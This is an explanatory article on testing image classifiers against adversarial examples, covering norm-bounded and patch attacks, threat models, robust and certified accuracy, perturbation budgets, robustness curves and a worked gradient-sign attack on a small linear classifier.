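# Norm-bounded and patch attacks as robustness tests for image classifiers

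## Adversarial examples and how robustness is scored

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong even though the correct answer is meant to stay the same. Attacks on image classifiers usually take one of two forms. A norm-bounded attack may change any pixel, as long as the whole change stays below a fixed size in some measure of distance (a norm). An adversarial patch overwrites one small connected region with any pixels the attacker chooses and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. To test robustness with either kind of attack, researchers fix the limits, attack a model as hard as they can, and count the images it still classifies correctly.

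*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for testing models against adversarial examples. First, someone may actually attack the model, for instance to get an indecent picture past a content filter. Second, the test estimates a model's worst-case behavior better than random sampling does. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Third, the test measures a gap between machine and human vision that ordinary accuracy does not show.

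### Images, classifiers and gradients

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue brightness. Files usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these numbers by 255, so an image becomes a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest step an ordinary file can record is then 1/255, about 0.004.

Most tests use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel photographs, so $d$ = 32×32×3 = 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million photographs of varying size. Many models take them in at 224×224 pixels, which makes $d$ = 150,528, or 49 times as large as for CIFAR-10. Evaluators often attack only a sample of ImageNet. For example, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but a random 1,000 from ImageNet. Older papers also use MNIST,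 a set of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits.

A classifier is a function $f$ that turns the list $x$ into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is large when the model, with weights $\theta$, gives the correct class $y$ a low score relative to the other classes. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

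### Where the attacks came from

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $f(x+r)$ stands for the predicted class. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimiser, and for every network and image they tried they found a change that was difficult to see. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images.

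Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why such small changes work. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. Raising each value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$, and lowering each value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$, increases the score by $\epsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $d$ is the number of values. With $m$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 1/255, the increase is 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.9 for an ImageNet image, although no value moves by more than one step. Random noise does far less damage because its contributions mostly cancel. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to the worst-case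 change by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that neural networks, though not linear, were close enough to linear for a one-step attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method adds $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image. At $\epsilon$ = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Why adversarial examples exist is still an open question, but experiments do show the dependence on image size that the linear account predicts. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400 and found that attacks generally needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions.

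In *Adversarial Patch* (December 2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see and optimised a single sticker to work on many images. A well-known classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when the printed sticker was placed beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending against patches, credits Brown and colleagues with the first patch attack and names a concurrent one, LaVAN, that worked only on digital images.

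### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A robustness score means little without a written description of the attacker it refers to. Carlini and colleagues divide this description, called the threat model, into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a threat model is necessary because a claim of robustness should be falsifiable. If the attacker's limits are unstated, either no particular experiment can refute the claim "this model resists attacks" or any experiment does, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture.

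The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must output one particular wrong label. The attacker's capability is the perturbation budget, which is a norm and a radius $\epsilon$ for norm-bounded attacks, or the area and placement of the patch for patch attacks.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and gradients. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attackers, who know less, into three types. The first sees the model's output probabilities for each query, and the second sees only the predicted class. The third has no access to the model and attacks a substitute, hoping the result carries over. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing by an attacker who also knows how any defence works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, but a model that withstands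 weaker attackers may still fail against a white-box attacker.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions in use for an error on an altered image: the prediction differs from the prediction on the original image, from the true label of the altered image, or from the true label of the original. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. Robust accuracy normally uses the third, so the perturbation budget must be small enough, or the patch placed carefully enough, that the original label still applies.

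### Three scores from one hundred images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of the same test images that it still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is measured only over the images the model classified correctly before the attack, and is the share of those that the attack causes it to misclassify.

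| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 70 |
| Of these, turned into errors | 36 | 21 |
| Still correct | 54 | 49 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 49% |
| Attack success rate | 36/90 = 40% | 21/70 = 30% |

Model A wins on robust accuracy and model B wins on attack success rate. Neither figure is a mistake. The three scores obey

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

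so a model can make up for a higher success rate by starting with more correct answers. When clean accuracies are equal the two rankings always agree.

The choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate depends on the question. Robust accuracy suits somebody choosing which model to deploy under attack, since A gives more right answers there. Somebody studying what the attack does to a model may want to remove the effect of clean accuracy, and Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) chose success rate for this reason in *RobustBlack*. But success rate does not remove that effect fully. The 30 images that B gets wrong before the attack drop out of its denominator, and they may well be the hard ones that an attack would have flipped most easily. The extreme case is a classifier that answers "cat" to everything, which Fawzi and colleagues point out is perfectly robust and useless. On a balanced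 ten-class test, its attack success rate is 0%, while its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. Carlini and colleagues accordingly ask for clean accuracy alongside any robustness figure.

Definitions also differ between papers. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all test images rather than by those initially classified correctly. The formula in *RobustBlack* counts every changed prediction over the whole test set. If the attack on model B also changed the predictions for 24 of the 30 images it had already misclassified, this formula would give 45% instead of the 30% in the table.

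A smaller problem is that attacks sometimes correct errors by accident, so the drop in accuracy understates their success rate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across 36 models and 19 attacks, estimates based on the drop in accuracy alone were on average 3.09 percentage points too low. Attacking only the images that the model classified correctly beforehand, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do, avoids the problem and makes the identity above exact.

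### An attack bounds robustness from above, a proof from below

Ideally, a robustness score would be the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Djilani and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for the usual norm budgets even with a single-layer network. An attack tries only some of the allowed changes. If it finds one that causes an error, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the attack was too weak to find it, and the score is the same in both cases.

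Robust accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Model A's 54% might fall to 47% if a second attack fools it on seven more of the 100 images. The figure can never rise if an image counts as robust only when the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst example. Comparing two models' scores under attack means comparing two upper bounds, and one may be much looser than the other.

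Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a method proves that no allowed change alters the answer. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that both conditions must hold, since a wrong answer can also be provably stable. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a proof method may fail on an image that is safe. If a method certified 30 of model A's images, the model's true robust accuracy would lie between 30% and 47%.

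The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be wide in practice. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds on robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model with 81.1% clean accuracy. When the total change to an image was limited to 36/255 in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary straight-line distance), the model kept 76.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and had a certified accuracy of 69.9%. At three times that radius, the figures were 62.6% and 40.4%, so about 22% of the images withstood AutoAttack but were not proved safe.

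Some papers report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so attacks give a lower bound on it and certificates give an upper bound. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes AutoAttack as giving a lower bound on error that might be far too low. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof of robustness covers only the particular images tested. Some certification methods also give only probabilistic guarantees. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes this of randomised smoothing, which certifies a smoothed version of the classifier.

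### Training on attacked images

The most widely used way to raise these scores is adversarial training, which attacks the training images afresh as the model learns and trains on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images equal weight. On MNIST this cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation over a maximisation:

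$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

$S$ is the set of changes the budget allows. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest for a given image and weights. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst loss small on average over images $x$ and labels $y$. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two steps, attacking a batch of images, updating the weights on the attacked versions, then attacking the next batch using the new weights.

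Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains only "no change". If the inner maximum were exact and the loss were small everywhere, no allowed attack could succeed. But training only approximates the maximum, so a model trained against a weak attack may learn to resist that attack and little else. Mądry and colleagues trained against projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many steps. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

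### Two kinds of network

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, most commonly from the ResNet family. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3×3 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and if an object moves, the response to it moves too. Stacking layers widens the neighbourhood, so the network usually combines information from opposite corners of the image only in its deep layers.

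*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the image into squares. The paper calls these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. A 224×224 pixel image yields 196 squares of 16×16 pixels. A linear map turns the 768 numbers in each square into a vector called a token, and the model adds a learned code for the square's position. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted mix of all the others, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence one another from the first layer.

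Transformers have to learn much of the spatial structure that convolution builds in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their models, when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, fell a few percentage points short of ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the best convolutional networks only after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. So a difference in robustness between the two designs can easily reflect differences in their training sets instead.

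## Choosing what the attacker may change: norms, budgets and patch sizes

Before running a norm-bounded attack, a tester has to choose a norm and a radius $\epsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the change to the image, a list with one entry $\delta_i$ for each of its $d$ colour values. Researchers measure its size in four ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}.$$

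The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Limiting it to $\epsilon$ lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to $\epsilon$, which tends to look like faint noise or texture. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. It squares each change, so large changes use up disproportionately more of the budget. The attacker therefore usually spreads the change out, but can put more of it where the model is sensitive. The $\ell_1$ norm is the total change. Ten small changes count as much as one change ten times the size, and attacks under this limit tend to change a few values by a large amount, which shows up as specks. The $\ell_0$ count (strictly not a norm, since doubling $\delta$ leaves it the same) limits how many values, or in many papers how many pixels, may change, regardless of how much each one changes. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats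 to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks produced square noise patterns that grew more prominent with the budget, while $\ell_1$ noise stayed fairly localised as long as the budget was small.

### The usual budgets and where they came from

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| $\ell_1$ | 12 | 40 |
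| Patch, share of image area | 0.4% or 2.4% | 1% to 3%, or about 5% |

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, and others kept that limit. ImageNet budgets started out larger, and the three adversarially trained ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues tested in 2019 all came from papers that aimed at 16/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust models, with budgets fixed at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and $\ell_2$ 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 for ImageNet. The other three norm budgets in the table are the ones that *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses as reference points for AutoAttack.

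Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier papers, reasoning that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the allowed set. This does not single out 8/255, because a label that survives a change of 8/255 also survives 6/255 and may well survive 10/255. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this objection, reports finding no rigorous argument for the usual values, and suggests that the choice is purely empirical. The $\ell_2$ budget has also varied. Dong and colleagues used 1.0 on CIFAR-10, twice today's figure. These budgets are conventions, and their main merit is that so many published scores use them.

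Patch sizes are conventions too. The CIFAR-10 percentages correspond to squares of 2×2 and 5×5 pixels in a 32×32 image. On a 224×224 image, a 32×32 square covers 2.04% of the area, a 39×39 square 3.03% and a 50×50 square 4.98%. Even a small patch can hide a small object, depending on its position, so limiting the percentage does not guarantee that the label stays correct.

### Converting one budget into another

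If every value in an image moves by $\epsilon$, the change has $\ell_2$ norm $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\ell_1$ norm $\epsilon d$, where $d$ is the number of values. For CIFAR-10, with $d$ = 3,072 and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the $\ell_2$ norm is 1.74, over three times the usual budget, and the $\ell_1$ norm is 96.4, eight times the usual budget. For ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, with $\epsilon$ = 4/255, the $\ell_2$ norm is 6.09, twice the usual budget, and the $\ell_1$ norm is 2,361, which is 59 times the usual budget.

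It does not follow that the $\ell_\infty$ test is the harder one. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 can move every value by only 2.3/255, but can also spend everything on one value and move it by 0.5, sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the general condition. For two norms with $p < q$, neither allowed set contains the other when

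$$\epsilon_q < \epsilon_p < d^{\,1/p - 1/q}\,\epsilon_q.$$

For $\ell_1$ against $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, this puts the $\ell_1$ budget between 0.031 and 96.4. Below the lower end, an $\ell_1$ attacker could not change any value by more than the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Above the upper end, the attacker could make every change that the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. The usual budget of 12 is well inside this range, and all the other pairs of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets in the table also meet the condition. When Croce and Hein ran $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks on normally trained models, none of the adversarial examples from either attack lay within the other attack's limit.

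A high score in one norm therefore promises little in another. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues put through AutoAttack show how far apart the scores can be:

| Norm used in training | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_1$ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| $\ell_1$ | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

The first model wins by 31 points under $\ell_\infty$ and loses by 43 under $\ell_1$, and the two are nearly level under $\ell_2$.

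Robustness in two norms at once implies some robustness in a third. Croce and Hein calculated the smallest $\ell_2$ change that exceeds both an $\ell_1$ limit and an $\ell_\infty$ limit. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, a model with a guarantee under both limits also has one for $\ell_2$ changes up to 0.22, less than half the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For a linear classifier, the guarantee extends to every weighted average of the changes allowed under the two limits, because the decision boundary is flat. This raises the $\ell_2$ radius to 0.61, which covers the usual budget. Croce and Hein used this result to train networks that behave linearly in a wide region around each training image.

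Image size complicates $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2 allows an average change of $2/\sqrt{d}$ per value, so the same budget is stricter on a larger image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) keeps the average constant by raising the radius in proportion to the side of the image, from 2 at 224 pixels to 4 at 448. But the attacker can then move 16 values from one end of their range to the other instead of 4, so the two tests are still not equivalent. Dong and colleagues divided the $\ell_2$ length by $\sqrt{d}$ and allowed 0.032 on ImageNet, which at 224×224 pixels is a length of 12.3, four times the budget in the table. Anyone comparing $\ell_2$ scores from different papers needs to check both the radius and the resolution.

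### Comparing a patch with a change to every pixel

A 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image contains 3,072 colour values. If each value changes by the maximum of 1, the patch has an $\ell_1$ size of 3,072, compared with 2,361 for changing every value in the image by 4/255. The actual maximum depends on the image underneath. A black or white value can change by 1 but a mid-grey one only by 0.5, so this maximum lies between 1,536 and 3,072.

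The totals are similar, but the patch concentrates its change in 2% of the pixels. Its $\ell_2$ length can reach 55.4, nine times that of the full 4/255 change, and it can move a single value 64 times as far. Neither allowed set contains the other. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can alter all 50,176 pixels, compared with at most 1,024 for the patch attacker, but can darken a white pixel by only 0.016, whereas the patch attacker can turn it black. The two sets share only changes of at most 4/255 per value that fit inside one 32×32 window.

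On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 patch fits within the usual $\ell_1$ budget of 12, because it changes at most 12 colour values, each by at most 1. A model that was truly robust at that budget would therefore withstand every 2×2 patch in every position. A good score against an $\ell_1$ attack does not prove such robustness, because the score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The argument fails for 5×5 patches, whose $\ell_1$ size can reach 75, and on ImageNet, where a budget of 40 is only enough to completely reverse 13 pixels.

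### Limiting how concentrated an attack may be

Many attacks lie between a faint change everywhere and a total change in one spot. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, explored this range by adding a cap $c$ on each value to an ordinary $\ell_1$ budget $B$:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

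At $c = 1$ this is the usual $\ell_1$ test. Lowering $c$ forces the attacker to spread the same total over more values. The experiments used three existing $\ell_1$ attacks (APGD, SLIDE and FMN) on six normally trained models, with $B = 4$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and $B = 20$ for ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, the table gives the tightest cap, out of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 over 255, that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate, followed by the success rates without and with that cap.

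| Model | APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 (96.0% → 92.7%) | 32/255 (90.8% → 88.6%) | 16/255 (96.0% → 92.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 (96.9% → 93.0%) | 32/255 (89.3% → 88.1%) | 16/255 (96.4% → 95.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 (97.5% → 93.9%) | 32/255 (93.3% → 91.8%) | 8/255 (96.2% → 92.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 (97.4% → 98.3%) | 8/255 (91.4% → 87.3%) | 2/255 (92.2% → 89.9%) |
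| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 (89.0% → 85.0%) | 8/255 (86.3% → 83.4%) | 8/255 (89.7% → 88.8%) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 (63.5% → 67.3%) | 8/255 (71.1% → 68.3%) | 16/255 (76.0% → 74.0%) |

All 18 caps are at most 32/255. In the median case, the largest single change fell by 80% and the number of values carrying the change nearly tripled. Several caps are at or below the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for the same dataset. With APGD on ImageNet, for example, the capped changes would be allowed in an ordinary 4/255 test. So $\ell_1$ attacks on normally trained models tend to concentrate their changes more than necessary.

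To check whether the capped attacks had simply used less of their budget, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped APGD attack with the same total that each successful capped attack had used. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap, with the change spread over roughly 215 values. With the cap, the median largest change was 0.016, and the change was spread over roughly 1,770 values. The cap also has to apply while the attack is running. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, trimming finished FMN attacks to 16/255 left a success rate of 3.8%, while searching within the cap from the start gave 91.9%.

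APGD's success rate on the vision transformer rose from 63.5% to 67.3% under the cap, and reached 78.8% at 32/255. A smaller allowed set cannot make the best possible attack stronger, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples in its allowed set. The capped SLIDE runs also used a different projection step, so the SLIDE figures do not isolate the effect of the cap.

Adversarially trained models behaved less uniformly. For a transformer trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, no cap kept 95% of APGD's success on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. One would expect this of a model that has learned to resist small changes everywhere, since attacks must then rely on large changes in a few places. However, SLIDE kept its success against the ImageNet version at a cap of 4/255, so the pattern depends on the attack as well as the model.

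Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, studied robust models with a far larger total budget. They allowed an average change of 4/255 per value, with a local cap that varied around 12/255. On a 224×224 image, the total is 2,361, the same as changing every value by 4/255, but the attacker may roughly triple the change on a third of the image and leave the rest alone. They also added a term to the attack's objective that favours locations where the correct class's score is most sensitive. On ten robust models, this raised attack success by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best matched attack without the term. The unguided attacks put about 11% of their change into the most sensitive 10% of locations, barely more than an even spread, while the guided ones put 19% to 30% there. The guided attack still did not beat a version of APGD built for $\ell_1$ limits.

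Together the two papers put dense and localised attacks on a single scale, but the attacks they cover are still far from patch attacks. Neither paper requires the changed pixels to be adjacent. The first uses an ImageNet budget of 20, less than a hundredth of what a 32×32 patch can reach, and the second never changes a value by much more than 12/255.

### One budget or a whole curve

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a curve. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ if the model is wrong already. Over $N$ test images, robust accuracy as a function of the budget is

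$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[\,d(x) > \epsilon\,].$$

The curve of accuracy against budget starts at clean accuracy and can only fall. A minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest successful change to each image, estimates the whole curve in one run. Attacks with a fixed budget have to run again for each point.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) compares two linear classifiers whose ranking depends on the attack budget. One averages many inputs that each carry a weak signal of strength $\eta$. It is very accurate, but an $\ell_\infty$ change of $2\eta$ reverses the signal. The other uses a single strong input and is less accurate, but no change smaller than 1 alters its predictions. The first is more accurate under attack at small budgets and the second at large ones, so testing at a single budget cannot show both results.

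The accuracy curves of real models also cross as the budget grows. Dong and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training. Under a multi-step attack, TRADES was more accurate at 8/255 (56.8% to 48.3%) and still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255), but it was behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). Scionis and colleagues drew curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each, and ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, and under $\ell_\infty$ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

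These counts overstate how unstable the usual rankings are. Some changes in rank are inevitable, because a ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy at very small budgets, and all the models are close to zero accuracy at very large ones. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that swapped places at $\ell_\infty$ budgets above the usual one. At 38/255, where two models swap places in Dong and colleagues' data, the image may be too damaged for the original label to be a fair standard.

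Still, some reversals are large. Under $\ell_2$, one CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes leads another, trained against three norms, by 71.1% to 58.9% at the usual budget of 0.5, but the second model overtakes it at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues also score each model by the area under its curve, as a share of the area for a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the best model in the pool. By this measure the second model is slightly ahead, 60.4% to 59.5%. The area score avoids choosing a budget, but it includes budgets at which nobody has checked the labels, and it changes if the pool of models changes. The curve itself is more informative if the reader knows the largest budget at which the labels can be trusted. Carlini and colleagues recommend continuing the curve until accuracy reaches 0%, partly because a curve that never gets there suggests a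 faulty attack.

More searching for adversarial examples can only lower a model's curve. So if a quick attack already puts a new model's curve below an old model's thoroughly tested one, the new model is less robust and needs no further testing.

### Do norms measure similarity?

Norm limits were originally meant to keep changes invisible, but critics object that norms are a poor guide to what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but large in any norm. For example, shifting an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel reverses every value, the largest possible change, but a viewer still sees the same stripes. Erasing a few important edges, by contrast, can change what people see while remaining small in norm. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*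 (2019) concludes that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of attacked images and state that the norms do not correlate with human judgement.

Even with the same norm and budget, some attacks are easier to see than others. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images attacked with a budget of 16/255, ten from each of four methods, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the methods by visibility but don't measure how often people would notice an attack unprompted.

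Whether people notice a change of a given size also depends on the picture. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared high-resolution photographs with attacked copies and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, about what guessing among three answers would give, and 61% of the time at 8/255. Yet in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, a majority of six election-security experts judged $\ell_\infty$ changes of 16/255 to election-system images imperceptible. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for the usual budgets. For a robustness score, whether people notice the change matters less than whether they still give small CIFAR-10 images the right label at 8/255.

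Defenders of norm limits mostly concede the mismatch but argue that the limits are still useful. Anyone can check whether a change is within the limit, and every model faces the same set of allowed changes. Attacks can also search that set efficiently, because a simple operation brings an oversized change back within the limit, such as clipping each value for $\ell_\infty$ or shrinking the whole change for $\ell_2$. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones, though passing it proves much less. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that norms can help even with rotations, since one can describe a rotation by its parameters and apply the norm limit to them.

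An alternative is to limit a distance that tracks human judgement better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this with LPIPS, which feeds both images to a neural network and compares the network's internal activations, using weights fitted to human ratings. But because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it is itself open to adversarial examples. *E-LPIPS* (2019) moved one picture towards a quite different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting images looked different from the originals to people, despite the small LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found the reverse failure, in which changes that people could not see often altered which of two images was closer to a third according to a metric. Mangal and colleagues conclude that an attacker could fool the classifier and the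 similarity metric at the same time, and that any proof that relied on the metric would be unsound.

Learned distances are safer as a second measurement alongside a norm limit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for its 8/255 attacks, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for high-quality JPEG compression. In *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, mean LPIPS more than doubles from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255, and reaches 0.40 at 32/255.

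## Running projected gradient descent

After fixing the norm and the radius, a tester searches the allowed changes for one that causes an error, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats a simpler one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and brings the image back within the radius after each step.

### One full-size step

The fast gradient sign method adds $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image, so a colour value with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a huge gradient. For targeted attacks, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a version that computes the loss for the chosen wrong class $t$ instead of the correct class $y$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for $t$.

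A linear classifier small enough to attack by hand shows why discarding the size of the gradient makes sense under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

### A linear classifier attacked by hand

In a small example, a classifier with weights $w$ = (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and bias −1.65 receives an "image" of four values, $x$ = (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5). It outputs "yes" when its score, $w \cdot x$ − 1.65, is positive. Here the score is 1.8 − 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.25 − 1.65 = 0.5. If "yes" is correct, the attacker has to remove this margin of 0.5.

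A change $\delta$ alters the score by $3\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3 + 0.5\delta_4$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets each value move by up to 0.1 regardless of how far the others move. The attacker should therefore move every value to its limit, even the fourth, which has little effect on the score. Lowering the values with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight gives the image (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4). The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.65, to −0.15, which flips the answer. An attacker who kept the proportions of the gradient and scaled it to fit the budget would change the image by (−0.1, 0.033, −0.067, −0.017). That lowers the score by only 0.475, to 0.025, so the answer does not flip.

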